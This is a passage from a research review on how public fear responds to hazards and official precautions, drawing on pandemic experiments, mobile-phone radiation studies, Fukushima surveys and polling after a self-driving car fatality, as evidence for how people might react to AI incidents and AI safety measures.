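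The similarity is stronger evidence if the experiment could have detected a small difference. Democrats supplied 7,728 ratings and Republicans 6,724. (The article lists 5,972 ratings from 1,439 independents, but each person gave four ratings, so the true number of people is probably 1,493, with two digits swapped.) Each detail had three versions, so each version received about 2,576 Democratic and 2,241 Republican ratings.

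The effect of, say, falling rather than rising cases compares two versions within each party, and the party difference then compares those two effects. Four groups of ratings therefore contribute random error. If about half the people in each group are afraid, which is the least favourable case, the standard error of the party difference is

√(0.25 × (2/2,576 + 2/2,241)) ≈ 0.0204,

or about 2.04 points.

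Researchers usually want an experiment to have 80% power, meaning that if a difference of a given size is real, they would find it in 80 out of 100 repetitions. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance, and another 0.84 allow for the bad luck that would otherwise make half of all repetitions fall short. The smallest party difference that the experiment could reliably detect is therefore

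(1.96 + 0.84) × 2.04 ≈ 5.7 points.

The same method gives the chance of detecting differences of other sizes.

| True difference between the parties' effects | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 16% |
| 3 points | 31% |
| 4 points | 50% |
| 6 points | 84% |
| 8 points | 97% |

The calculation doesn't account for each person having given four ratings. This should change the numbers only slightly, because the computer chose new details for each scenario.

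Whether cases fell clearly mattered a great deal to people in both parties, and to a roughly similar degree. The experiment found no party difference in this effect, though it would usually have found a gap of even 6 points, which is less than a fifth of the total effect. If falling cases had calmed Republicans only half as much as Democrats, the gap would have been around 16 points, and the experiment would almost certainly have found it.

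The evidence is much weaker for severity and speed. If faster spread had raised fear by 4 points among Democrats and not at all among Republicans, the experiment would have missed the difference half the time. The same is true if it had raised fear by 8 points in one party and 4 in the other. If faster spread had lowered fear by 3 points in one party and not changed it in the other, the experiment would have missed the difference about seven times in ten. The results therefore don't show whether the parties responded alike to severity and speed or whether one barely responded.

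Similar effects also don't mean similar levels of fear, since Republicans could be less afraid than Democrats in every scenario and still calm down by the same amount when cases fall. People can also agree on what is frightening but disagree on policy. *Executive Power in Crisis*, an experiment with more than 8,000 American adults, found that party and ideology strongly predicted what people thought of pandemic policies.

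Bechtel and colleagues suggest that partisan bias may affect a basic emotion like fear less than it affects stated attitudes, especially early in a pandemic, before the parties have settled into opposing positions. They also suggest that partisan disputes over pandemic policy come from political leaders rather than from voters applying different standards. The experiment tests neither idea, though the second fits the absence of party leaders from the scenarios.

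### An imaginary outbreak during a real one

Participants read about an imaginary pandemic during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many states' stay-at-home orders had just expired or were about to, and the virus was reaching rural areas that had seen few cases. Bechtel and colleagues consider this timing a strength, because people might have found the scenarios unrealistic in a normal year. That is reasonable, but the timing also makes the answers harder to interpret. A participant who was already frightened of COVID-19 might agree with "I feel worried, fearful, or frightened" whatever the scenario said, which would make all the effects look smaller.

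Reading that cases had fallen in an invented outbreak could hardly have removed many people's fear of the real one, so the large effect of falling cases probably reflects, at least in part, how participants thought they would feel. Such predictions may follow the logic of the situation (cases are falling, so I would be calmer) more closely than participants' actual emotions would.

Rating four scenarios in a row could also have drawn participants' attention to whatever changed between them. The researchers checked for this by comparing the first round of answers with later ones, and the effects were quite similar. The effects were also similar for men and women, across age groups, and regardless of people's exposure to the virus or knowledge of its symptoms. They were somewhat weaker among non-white participants.

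Bechtel and colleagues preregistered their research questions, experimental design and survey questions, but not their statistical model, so they could decide after seeing the data how to combine the four statements and where to set the cutoff for fear. These choices matter little for an effect of 30 points, which also appeared when they analysed each statement separately, weighted the sample to match the population, or used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. A small effect like that of speed is more likely to depend on such choices, though the stricter threshold did not change the speed findings either.

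The bigger obstacles to applying the results to AI are that the scenarios named no party and stated the outcome as a fact. Participants read only about "the state government". Some may have pictured their own governor, but they weren't told whether a Democrat or a Republican had issued the order, and no opposing politician called it an overreaction. A narrator they had no reason to doubt told them that cases had fallen. In real life they would have heard this from officials with an interest in claiming success. Bechtel and colleagues point out that a government has an incentive to hide its failures, and that the opposition has an incentive to discredit even policies that worked.

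Such disputes could produce a large partisan gap in fear even if everyone responded to results the same way. Suppose 80% of the governing party's supporters believe that a hazard has shrunk, but only 40% of the opposition's supporters do (again, these numbers are invented). If that belief makes each person 32 points less likely to be afraid, the two groups' levels of fear will differ by about 13 points. AI leaves more room for such disagreement than an epidemic does because there is no agreed count of cases. Researchers could adapt most of the experiment to AI by replacing the disease with a malfunctioning system, but they would struggle to write a final sentence about the outcome that resembled what people hear in real life.

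## Experiments on precautions and official messages

Stricter measures did little to frighten people in the pandemic experiment, but its participants had just read that the disease was deadly. Mobile-phone radiation is a better test of whether a precaution can alarm people by itself, because most health authorities see no convincing evidence that the radiation harms anyone. Even so, authorities in 20 of 35 countries recommend precautions such as using a headset (Böhmert, 2018, *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*). Some officials also hoped that precautions would reduce public worry.

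On average, precautions have made mobile phones and phone masts seem slightly more dangerous. There is much less evidence that precautions make people afraid. Experiments on official messages during the pandemic provide little evidence about fear, because nearly all measured what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

### Precautions against mobile-phone radiation

In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) wrote that they knew of no earlier experiment on whether news of a precaution changes how risky something seems. In October 2003, they gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck, in Austria, a short text about "electrosmog", a popular name for the electromagnetic fields that phones and masts emit. The text mentioned a debate about possible risks and said that an international commission on radiation protection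 considered the existing limits adequate to protect the public.

One group read nothing more, while three others each read about a precaution as well. One of these read that the commission recommended keeping exposure as low as possible. Another read that many local communities wanted masts kept away from schools and hospitals. The third read that Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods.

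Participants then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog, from 1 to 7. Those who had read about a precaution felt more threatened, and it mattered little which precaution, although the result for keeping exposure low fell just short of statistical significance. The published test statistic implies that the precautions account for about 5% of the variation in ratings. If all three had the same effect, each raised the average rating by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings are spread).

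None of these texts described an action by the participants' own government. An Austrian who reads that Switzerland has tightened its limits learns that the Swiss now have more protection than she does. If she reads that communities are demanding a rule about schools, she may conclude that no such rule exists. She might have felt safer if Austria had tightened its own limits. The experiment therefore shows how people react to calls for precaution or to precautions taken elsewhere, and is weaker evidence about how they react when their own government acts.

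Wiedemann and Schütz ran a smaller experiment with 84 people in March 2004. This time, some participants read that, as a precaution, many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts go. They felt slightly more threatened than those who did not read this, but the difference could have been chance. Their trust that public health was protected was about half a standard deviation lower.

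Larger studies, mostly by the same group of researchers, have also found the effect on perceived threat. *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 639 people at two Swiss universities and found that news of precautions increased perceived risk. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) found the same among 3,902 students in nine countries.

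Böhmert combined the experiments in which the precaution was the only difference between two texts. On average, a precaution raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.14 standard deviations and of masts by 0.18. The effect on the perceived risk of electromagnetic fields in general was similar, at 0.15, but not statistically significant. These averages are about a third of the effect in the first Austrian experiment. Early, small experiments often overstate effects.

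A shift of 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations is small. If half of the people who read no precaution scored above some cutoff for worry, reading one would put another 6 or 7 in every 100 above it. In the pandemic experiment, falling cases changed the share of frightened people by about five times as much, although the questions were different.

Two studies suggest that the same precaution alarms some people and calms others, which the averages don't show. In an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, described by Böhmert, concern rose in about 35% of participants after they read about precautions, stayed the same in roughly half and fell in the rest. In a British survey about a government leaflet on phones, 40% to 50% of people said that each precaution had increased their sense of risk, and 20% to 30% said that it had reduced their sense of risk, though people are not always good at reporting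 what changed their minds.

### A failure to replicate

Most of these experiments used students, but Boehmert (also spelled Böhmert), Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, tested 1,717 Australian adults, with quotas for age, gender and region. Their texts were closer to a real government message than those used in Austria. One group read that Australia's radiation safety agency had found no established evidence of harm within the legal limits. Another read the same text followed by an admission that harm "cannot be completely ruled out" and a list of the agency's recommendations, such as keeping calls short.

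Participants rated how dangerous a phone's fields are during a call, again from 1 to 7. The average was 4.21 after the safety text alone and 4.35 after the safety text with precautions. The difference was not statistically significant, so the researchers reported that they could not replicate the earlier effect.

This result doesn't clearly conflict with the earlier ones. The difference of 0.14 points is about 0.1 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.24 points either way. The average effect in Böhmert's pooled analysis would be about 0.2 points on this scale, well within that range. With about 280 people in each group, the experiment would have failed to detect an effect of that size about six times in ten. The result makes a large effect on the general public unlikely, but the experiment can't distinguish a small effect from none.

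Boehmert and colleagues also tried to write a less alarming message. In earlier focus groups, participants had found it contradictory to be told both that there was no evidence of risk and that they should take care. One said, "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on." The researchers therefore told one group that the advice was only for people who were concerned regardless of the science, but this made no significant difference.

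Another group read an explanation of why the precautions work, including a table showing that holding the phone five centimetres from the ear cuts exposure by 89%. These readers came to believe more strongly in the precautions. But their rating of the danger of calling without precautions rose from 4.55 to 5.05, while their rating with precautions barely changed, from 3.11 to 3.03. They seem to have inferred from the effectiveness of the precautions that there was more danger to protect against.

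The text about effectiveness was also by far the longest, and it said that most of a person's exposure comes from the phone, not the mast. Either feature could explain the rise. Still, a government that promotes an AI safety rule by explaining how much danger it removes could cause a similar rise.

### Feeling threatened without feeling anxious

People may rate a threat as higher without feeling more afraid, so Böhmert measured both perceived threat and anxiety in 298 Australian students. Half read only a reassuring text about exposure limits, and the rest also read that some experts strongly advise against young children using mobile phones at all. A similar pair of texts dealt with phone masts near schools.

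Reading about precautions raised the perceived threat from phones by about 0.31 standard deviations but had no significant effect on the perceived threat from masts. Participants who had read about precautions felt slightly less anxious when questioned, averaging 36.7 on a standard questionnaire compared with 38.7 for the others, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

The standard deviations and group sizes that Böhmert reports give a margin of error of about 2.4 points for this difference, so the results are compatible with anything from a 4.4-point fall in anxiety to a 0.4-point rise. A 0.4-point rise would be only about 0.04 standard deviations. The share of students with unusually high anxiety was almost the same in both groups (6 of 145 and 7 of 153).

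The questionnaire measured general anxiety rather than fear of phones, and participants answered it after many other questions, by which time a brief scare could have worn off. They had also read about a hazard that few people worry much about. Still, their answers are the most direct evidence in these experiments on whether a precaution makes people afraid, and they showed no sign that it did.

The effect on trust is less clear. Trust that public health was protected fell in the smaller Austrian experiment. Among the Australian students, it was 0.29 standard deviations lower for phones but unchanged for masts. The Swiss experiment found no improvement in trust. These results give no evidence that announcing a precaution makes people trust officials more, although the announcements often didn't come from the government.

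### Reassurance and playing down the danger

If a precaution can make a hazard seem worse, officials might prefer to tell people that they are safe. In Boehmert and colleagues' experiment, people who read the official safety text rated the danger of phone calls at 4.21, compared with 4.07 among people who read nothing before answering. The difference is not significant, so it doesn't show that reassurance backfires. But the safety text can't have calmed people much, since the margin of error allows a fall of only about 0.1 points.

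People who read a full message combining reassurance with precautions rated the danger 0.28 points higher than people who read nothing. This difference would be statistically significant on its own, but it is only suggestive because the researchers had not planned the comparison and their overall test of the three groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

A pandemic experiment included a blunter attempt to play down a danger. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisan endorsement experiments do not affect mass opinion on COVID-19*, surveyed 3,000 Americans on 21–23 March 2020, as lockdowns were beginning. Everyone read a warning from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, that the potential threat from COVID-19 was "very high". Some also read President Trump's statement that many people would get the virus and that "it's very mild".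 Other randomly chosen details were which party in Congress supported the CDC and whether experts thought the virus endangered the economy or border security.

The messages had no consistent effect on people's trust in eight institutions and leaders, or on their support for twenty policies. Gadarian and colleagues also tested whether the messages changed how concerned people were, but they had not registered this test in advance and treat it as exploratory. Republicans who read Trump's remark were less concerned about COVID-19, so playing down the danger appears to have worked in this group rather than backfired.

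Even that result is hard to interpret because of the wording. The sentence about Trump began by noting that he had declared a national emergency, so participants read about a drastic government response and a dismissal of the danger together. If the emergency declaration made people more concerned and "very mild" made them less concerned, the two effects would partly cancel out. And since everyone read the CDC's warning, the experiment can't show whether the warning frightened anyone. Gadarian and colleagues think the main obstacle was the flood of news that month, in which one more sentence had little effect. An experiment on AI would face the same obstacle in the days after a major incident.

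### Messages that changed intentions

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. The experiments compared the effects of endorsements by well-known people, official guidance and mandates, and factual information on people's intentions to get a vaccine or booster and their views on wearing masks. The researchers asked participants how worried they were about COVID-19 before showing them the messages but not afterward, so the experiments can't show whether any message changed fear.

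The table gives some of the main results. Each change is in the share of people who gave the answer that the message encouraged.

| Message | Who answered | Change (points) | Clear party difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses a vaccine, October 2020 | All adults | −9.2 | Yes |
| Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, endorses it, October 2020 | All adults | +5.5 | No |
| President Biden endorses it, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −9.7 | No |
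| CDC says only unvaccinated people need masks indoors, June 2021 | All adults | +6.0 | No |
| CDC says everyone should wear masks indoors, September 2021 | All adults | +1.5 | No |
| Details of how contagious the Delta variant is, September 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −1.0 (not significant) | No |
| Warning of a winter surge, with advice on boosters, late 2022 | Vaccinated adults without a booster | +8.3 | No |
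| The same warning, asked about their children | Adults with vaccinated children who lacked a booster | +16.2 | No |

Trump's endorsement made Democrats less willing to take the vaccine and strong Republicans somewhat more willing. CDC guidance moved both parties by about the same amount. When the researchers added only the words "Following CDC recommendations" to one of the answers about masks, more people chose that answer, whether the CDC had relaxed or tightened its advice. The effect was smaller for the stricter advice, perhaps partly because 68% of people already agreed with it.

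Unvaccinated people were slightly more willing to get a vaccine if they needed one to eat at a restaurant, attend a game or take a trip, but not if they needed one to go to a concert. Most of these results show no sign of a backlash against official requirements.

By April 2021, unvaccinated people, including Democrats, became less willing to take the vaccine after reading that Biden or Obama had endorsed it. Baxter-King and colleagues suggest that these people may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine, but they offer this as one possible explanation and didn't test it. People who were still unvaccinated by then were also an unusual group. Someone in the phone experiments who reasoned "they wouldn't recommend a headset if phones were safe" would be drawing a similar conclusion.

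The warning about a winter surge might have worked by frightening people or by reminding them that a booster was available. Either would make them more likely to want one, so a change in intentions can't show which happened.

*Information, partisanship, and preferences in a pandemic* (2023) shows more clearly that intentions do not reliably indicate fear. In December 2020, researchers gave each of 5,009 American adults one of nine short news items, chosen at random. Some were alarming, such as a record number of new cases. Others were more reassuring, such as a report that only one passenger had caught the virus on a flight with six infected people, where everyone wore masks.

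People who read that paediatricians wanted children back in classrooms were about 15 percentage points more likely to support in-person schooling than people who read about record cases, and 11 points more likely to expect to eat out in the next month. But the news had little effect on whether people felt very confident of avoiding infection, thought the virus was under control in their state, or planned to get vaccinated. Answers to these three questions changed by an average of 2.1 points, and only 8% of the tests were significant, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance.

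The article suggests that some of the news "helped mitigate fear", but the researchers didn't measure fear. Their closest measure was confidence in avoiding infection. People may have changed their plans because paediatricians or economic news gave them a reason to, without feeling any safer. The study also had no comparison group that read nothing. If people who read reassuring news were more willing to eat out than people who read about record cases, the reassuring news may have encouraged the first group, or the news of record cases may have discouraged the second.

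### Does a precaution alarm people mainly when the hazard is doubtful?

The risk-signal account predicts that a precaution will alarm people most when they don't already believe the hazard is serious. Comparing the results for phones and the pandemic supports this. The average phone precaution increased alarm by the equivalent of 6 or 7 points. The researchers in the pandemic experiment should have seen an effect that large from stricter measures, but they didn't.

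But the experiments differ in other ways that could explain the gap. The phone experiments compared a precaution with an assurance that existing limits were enough, so the precaution contradicted what people had just read. The pandemic experiment compared a lockdown with inaction, and its participants already knew the outcome when they rated their fear. The phone experiments also measured mainly perceived risk rather than fear.

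Precautions may raise fear by telling people about a risk they had not suspected, and differences between people who read about the same hazard give some support for this. Among female students in Böhmert's study who were not generally anxious, the precaution raised the perceived threat from phones from 1.96 to 2.53. Among more anxious women, it rose from 2.31 to 2.62. The calmer women changed more and ended up at nearly the same level, as one would expect if the anxious women already suspected what the precaution told the calmer ones. However, calm men showed no such rise, and Böhmert had not predicted the pattern. General anxiety is also only a rough guide to what someone believes about phones.

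Böhmert reports that in nine focus groups in Britain, people who were already concerned about phones tended to find the government's precautions worrying, while people who had paid less attention found them somewhat reassuring. This is roughly the reverse of what the risk-signal account predicts, though nine discussions aren't enough to establish how common these reactions are.

Only Wiedemann and Schütz came close to testing the question directly. In their experiment with 246 people, half of the texts included a sentence saying that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was enough. The precautions raised perceived threat by about the same amount with or without this sentence, which is weak evidence against the idea that doubt matters. The sentence had no effect on the other measures either, including how good people thought the science was, so it may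 not have made them feel more uncertain. With only about 30 people reading each of the eight versions, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

A better test would vary the strength of the evidence of danger and whether the participants' own government acts, then measure reported fear. Emergency measures against AI would plausibly alarm people more before a serious incident than after one, but nobody has shown this. The phone experiments suggest that the extra alarm would be small and might change what people say about the risk more than how they feel.

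## Public fear before and after real accidents and emergency measures

Real accidents have changed opinion much more than the phone experiments, which changed a sentence or two in a text about a hazard that few people worry about. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan in March 2011, residents near a Chinese nuclear plant rated the danger of nuclear power far higher than people in the same city had in 2008. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in such a car rose by ten percentage points.

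There is less evidence on how governments changed these reactions. The most informative case is Germany, where concern about the environment rose after Fukushima and fell back once the government moved to close the country's reactors. The decision may have caused part of that fall, but concern could have faded without it.

### Separating an event from everything else

When a before-and-after study questions different people each time, the two samples may differ by chance. As described earlier, other events may also have changed people's answers.

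A panel, which questions the same people each time, largely solves the first problem. If people's scores have a standard deviation of σ, and *n* people answer each time, the standard error of the change in the average is σ√(2/*n*) with separate samples. With a panel it is

σ√(2(1 − *r*)/*n*),

where *r* is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. If *r* is 0.8, a panel of 463 people measures a change as precisely as two separate samples of about 2,300 each.

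People drop out of panels, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. *Living and perceiving a crisis* (Briscese, Grignani and Stapleton, 2022) surveyed a panel of about 1,440 Americans from April to October 2020, but only 1,076 answered both the first and last surveys. The panel also started after the pandemic had reached the United States, so it can't show what people thought before the crisis. To measure that, researchers usually need a survey that was already running for some other reason.

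A panel doesn't solve the second problem either, because the same people might have changed their minds without the event. One solution is to compare the change with what happens in ordinary years. In an invented example, researchers interview people from January to summer. In a normal year, 30% of those interviewed before mid-March are very concerned about the environment, compared with 32% of those interviewed later. In a year with an accident in mid-March, the figures are 31% and 39%. The gap is eight points, but two points appear every year, perhaps because people who are hard to reach early on are a little more worried. The accident's estimated effect is therefore six points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the gap would still have been two points that year without the accident.

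Researchers can also compare people interviewed just before the event with people interviewed just after it. A shorter period leaves less time for other events to influence the answers, but it captures only the immediate reaction.

### Fukushima seen from China and Switzerland

In *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on the risk perception of residents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2013) surveyed separate samples of people before and after the disaster in Lianyungang, a Chinese coastal city next to the Tianwan nuclear plant and about 1,960 kilometres from Fukushima. They had 300 usable questionnaires from August 2008 and collected another 368 between 30 March and 7 April 2011, about three weeks after the disaster began.

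| Average score, from 1 to 5 | August 2008 | Spring 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of nuclear power | 2.82 | 4.62 |
| Perceived benefit | 3.27 | 2.50 |
| Trust in the government and nuclear companies | 3.15 | 2.81 |
| Acceptance of nuclear power | 3.34 | 2.65 |

Perceived risk rose by about one and a half times the standard deviation in the 2008 sample, which is very large for a survey of this kind. The rise was roughly ten times the average effect of a precaution in the mobile-phone experiments. People also agreed more with one another, as the spread of the scores halved. The average reached 4.62 out of 5, which left little room on the scale for a stronger reaction.

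More than two and a half years passed between the surveys, and the study has no comparison group, so some of the change may have other causes, though it is hard to think of one that could explain most of it. The bigger limitation is that these questions measured how people judged the risk of an accident to themselves and society, and people may have felt less frightened than their judgements suggest.

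Acceptance of nuclear power fell by much less than perceived risk rose. On general questions, such as whether China should use nuclear power at all, opposition grew by only 6 to 11 percentage points, and many former supporters became neutral. Opposition to building a nuclear plant in respondents' own city grew by 41 points. After an accident, people can evidently come to see a technology as dangerous without wanting their country to give it up.

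Before the Fukushima accident, people within 20 kilometres of the Tianwan plant accepted nuclear power more readily than people 20 to 40 kilometres away. Huang and colleagues suggest that the nearer residents were used to the plant, preferred to believe it was safe, or would have moved away if it had worried them. After the accident, acceptance fell most among these nearer residents. Both groups were about equally far from Fukushima, so the larger fall may have reflected concern about the reactor near their homes.

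Reactions to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster also depended on more than distance. Huang and colleagues cite surveys in which opposition to nuclear power rose sharply in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia but hardly at all in the United States. One proposed explanation is that Americans thought they could learn nothing about their own reactors from an accident at a Soviet one. Reactions to an AI incident may similarly depend on whether people blame one careless company or think any company's agents could do the same.

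The Swiss studies followed the same people over time, so they better show whose views changed. In *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Visschers and Siegrist (2013) surveyed 790 people five months before Fukushima and again directly after it. People became less accepting of nuclear power, less trusting and more negative about its risks and benefits. But their trust in the industry before the accident strongly influenced their trust afterwards.

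Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, added a third survey in October 2011. In German-speaking Switzerland, 463 people completed all three. Acceptance changed moderately on average, and people's answers correlated highly from one survey to the next. They conclude that attitudes were rather stable and that people interpreted the accident in light of their existing beliefs.

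A high correlation shows that people mostly kept their places relative to one another, so those who had liked nuclear power most still liked it most. The accident could still have had a large effect, because the correlation would have been perfect even if everyone's acceptance had fallen by exactly one point. The panel's "stable attitudes" are therefore compatible with *Reconciling nuclear risk*, a British study that describes the increase in opposition in Switzerland and Germany as notable and sustained. It reports that opinion in Sweden, France and Britain changed less or soon recovered.

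How long the reaction lasted varied by country. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018) surveyed the Tianwan area again three years after the Fukushima accident. Perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptance had all partly recovered, and the groups whose acceptance had fallen most had regained the most. But people were still more opposed to a nuclear plant in their own city than before the accident, and they had become less tolerant of serious incidents.

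In Japan itself, anxiety stayed high for more than a few weeks. *Risk Perception and Anxiety Regarding Radiation*, a review of research on the accident's effects, describes national surveys that asked about 51 hazards. A nuclear accident ranked 19th as a source of anxiety in 2008 and 2nd in 2012. A ranking doesn't show how anxious people were, but a jump of that size a year after the disaster is unlikely to reflect a passing scare.

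### The first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in autonomous mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. This case resembles a possible AI accident more closely than Fukushima does, because the machine was making decisions that people normally make. It also offers a direct measure of fear over time, because AAA, the American motoring organisation, had been polling drivers on whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle.

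*Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share who would be afraid had fallen from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December. It was 73% in the next survey, which AAA conducted on 5–8 April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death. That survey had a sample of 1,014 people and a margin of error of four points, according to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans*. If the December survey had a similar margin, the ten-point rise has a margin of nearly six, so the true rise was probably between 4 and 16 points.

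That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that Herzberg's death caused the rise. Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* notes that a driver also died that month in a Tesla Model X running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The survey can't separate the effects of the two deaths.

The estimated effect of the crashes also depends heavily on the baseline. Fear had dropped by 15 points during 2017, more than it rose after the crashes. If that drop was the start of a lasting decline, the crashes interrupted it, and their effect may have been larger than ten points. If the December figure was temporarily low, part of the rise was a return to normal. Measured against the average of the two 2017 surveys, fear rose by only 2.5 points.

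AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) highlights a larger jump in fear among millennials, from 49% to 64%, and calls it surprising because this generation had been the quickest to accept the technology. The difference could be real, since people who start out less afraid have more room to become afraid. But if millennials made up about a quarter of the sample, the margin of error on their change was around eleven points, so they may have reacted no differently from everyone else.

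AAA's main question also fit the accident poorly, because it was about riding in a self-driving car and Herzberg was crossing a road. In April 2018, AAA did ask about walking or cycling near self-driving vehicles, and 63% of adults said they would feel less safe.

Fear was slow to fall. AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) reports that 71% were afraid in January 2019, ten months after the crash. The drop from April 2018 is well within the margin of error, but the rise from December 2017 is not. The nuclear studies found a partial recovery after three years. AAA's series doesn't clearly show whether the same happened after the crash, because its later figures move up and down by as much as they did around the crash.

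| AAA survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the Tempe crash | 73% |
| January 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | about 60% |

The later surveys may not be comparable with the earlier ones. In April 2018, 20% of drivers would have trusted a self-driving vehicle and 7% were unsure. In 2024, 9% would have trusted one and 25% were unsure, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. In 2025, 13% would have trusted one, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. Excluding those who were unsure, 78% were afraid in April 2018, 88% in 2024 and about 82% in 2025. Fear therefore appears to have declined since the crash in the raw figures, but not when the unsure are excluded.

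Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found in February 2026 that 71% of adults would be uncomfortable riding in one. AAA reported the same percentage in January 2019, but it measured fear, which is stronger than discomfort. Among people who had taken a ride, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else. This difference may exist because riding makes people more comfortable or because people who are already comfortable are more likely to ride.

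Herzberg's death barely changed the danger on American roads, where crashes kill more than 39,000 people a year, according to federal figures cited in Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Yet fear of self-driving cars probably rose by several points afterwards. This fits Kasperson and colleagues' idea that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm people if it suggests that nobody has the system under control. It fits less well with the pandemic experiment, in which a hundredfold increase in infections raised fear by only a few points. But the experiment varied the number of people harmed by a disease that participants already knew was dangerous, while the crash showed people that a self-driving car could kill a pedestrian at all.

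### Germany after Fukushima

A poll commissioned by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety offers limited evidence that a government could have reversed this rise in fear. In the poll, 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. However, the group campaigns for such requirements, and respondents were predicting their own reaction to a rule that doesn't exist. Public reaction to something a government actually did would be better evidence.

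In real cases, strict measures and public fear often occur together because greater danger leads to both. Fear also influences governments, since politicians respond to worried voters. If a government acts when fear is at its peak, fear will probably fall afterwards whatever the government does, so the measure will look more effective than it was.

In a pandemic, the harm and the response can be even harder to tell apart. Briscese and colleagues found that Americans lost trust in public institutions, sometimes within weeks, when the crisis hit them directly, such as by costing them much of their income or putting someone they knew in hospital with COVID-19. But people could lose income because of the virus, because of measures against it, or because customers chose to stay at home, and the loss of trust doesn't show which of these they were reacting to. The finding is also about trust rather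 than fear.

The accident studies above don't separate the effect of an accident from the effect of the government's response. The Chinese government suspended applications for new nuclear plants after Fukushima, so by the time of the second survey some residents of Lianyungang may have been reacting to the suspension as well as the accident. The pandemic experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning severity and speed, which nobody can do with a real disaster.

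Germany comes closer to a fair test because the danger there hardly changed. Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2014), in *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action*, point out that German reactors faced almost no risk from tsunamis and were reputed to be among the safest in the world. Yet in a poll on 14 March 2011, 70% of Germans believed that a catastrophe like Fukushima could happen in Germany. The same day, the government announced a safety review of all 17 reactors and the temporary shutdown of the eight oldest. On 30 May it proposed a law to close those eight permanently and the rest by 2022.

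The study used annual interviews with the same Germans from a large household survey. About half of the 2011 interviews were before the accident and the rest after it. The researchers combined the methods described earlier by comparing each person's answers across years and early interviews with late ones, and by using the exact date of each interview.

After the Fukushima accident, environmental concern among Germans rose by about 20%. This appears to be a relative increase, which would be roughly six percentage points, since about 30% of Germans were environmentally concerned on average. More people also described themselves as very unwilling to take risks. Overall well-being did not change significantly, which suggests that most people who became concerned did not become distressed.

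After the government proposed the phase-out law, concern fell by about as much as it had risen. Goebel and colleagues conclude that the policy contributed to the fall. The 80 days between the accident and the law make their effects easier to separate than in many emergencies, where the harm and the response come at the same time.

The timing lets us separate the effect of the accident from that of the law, but not from that of the first shutdown, which came only three days after the earthquake. The rise in concern is therefore the combined effect of the disaster and the emergency measure. Shutting down the old reactors may have limited the rise, or it may have added to it by leading Germans to think their government considered the reactors dangerous. People who lived close to the oldest reactors reacted differently from other Germans, but they also differed in other ways, so this doesn't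 show which effect the shutdown had.

It is also hard to rule out that the initial rise faded on its own. If a rise of six points had halved every 40 days, only 1.5 points would have been left by 30 May, even without the law. The daily data should help separate the two explanations, since fading would appear as a steady decline through April and May, while the law could have an effect only once people had heard of it. But half a year of interviews is not much data for distinguishing a gradual decline from a sudden drop.

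To estimate what would have happened without the phase-out, Goebel and colleagues looked at Chernobyl in the same survey. That disaster also alarmed Germans, but no German phase-out followed within weeks. The comparison is useful, but Chernobyl released more radioactive material and was much closer to Germany, so concern might have lasted longer in 1986 for reasons unrelated to policy.

The fall in concern was particularly large among women, Green Party supporters and people living near the oldest reactors. The last group had the most to gain in safety from the closures, so their lower concern suggests that people respond when a government removes a nearby hazard. The Greens had campaigned for a phase-out for decades and may have reported less concern because the government had adopted one, even if they felt no safer. That would be the thermostatic effect described earlier. The question was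 about concern for the environment, which also covers pollution and wildlife, so the answers can't show whether people felt relieved or were satisfied with the policy.

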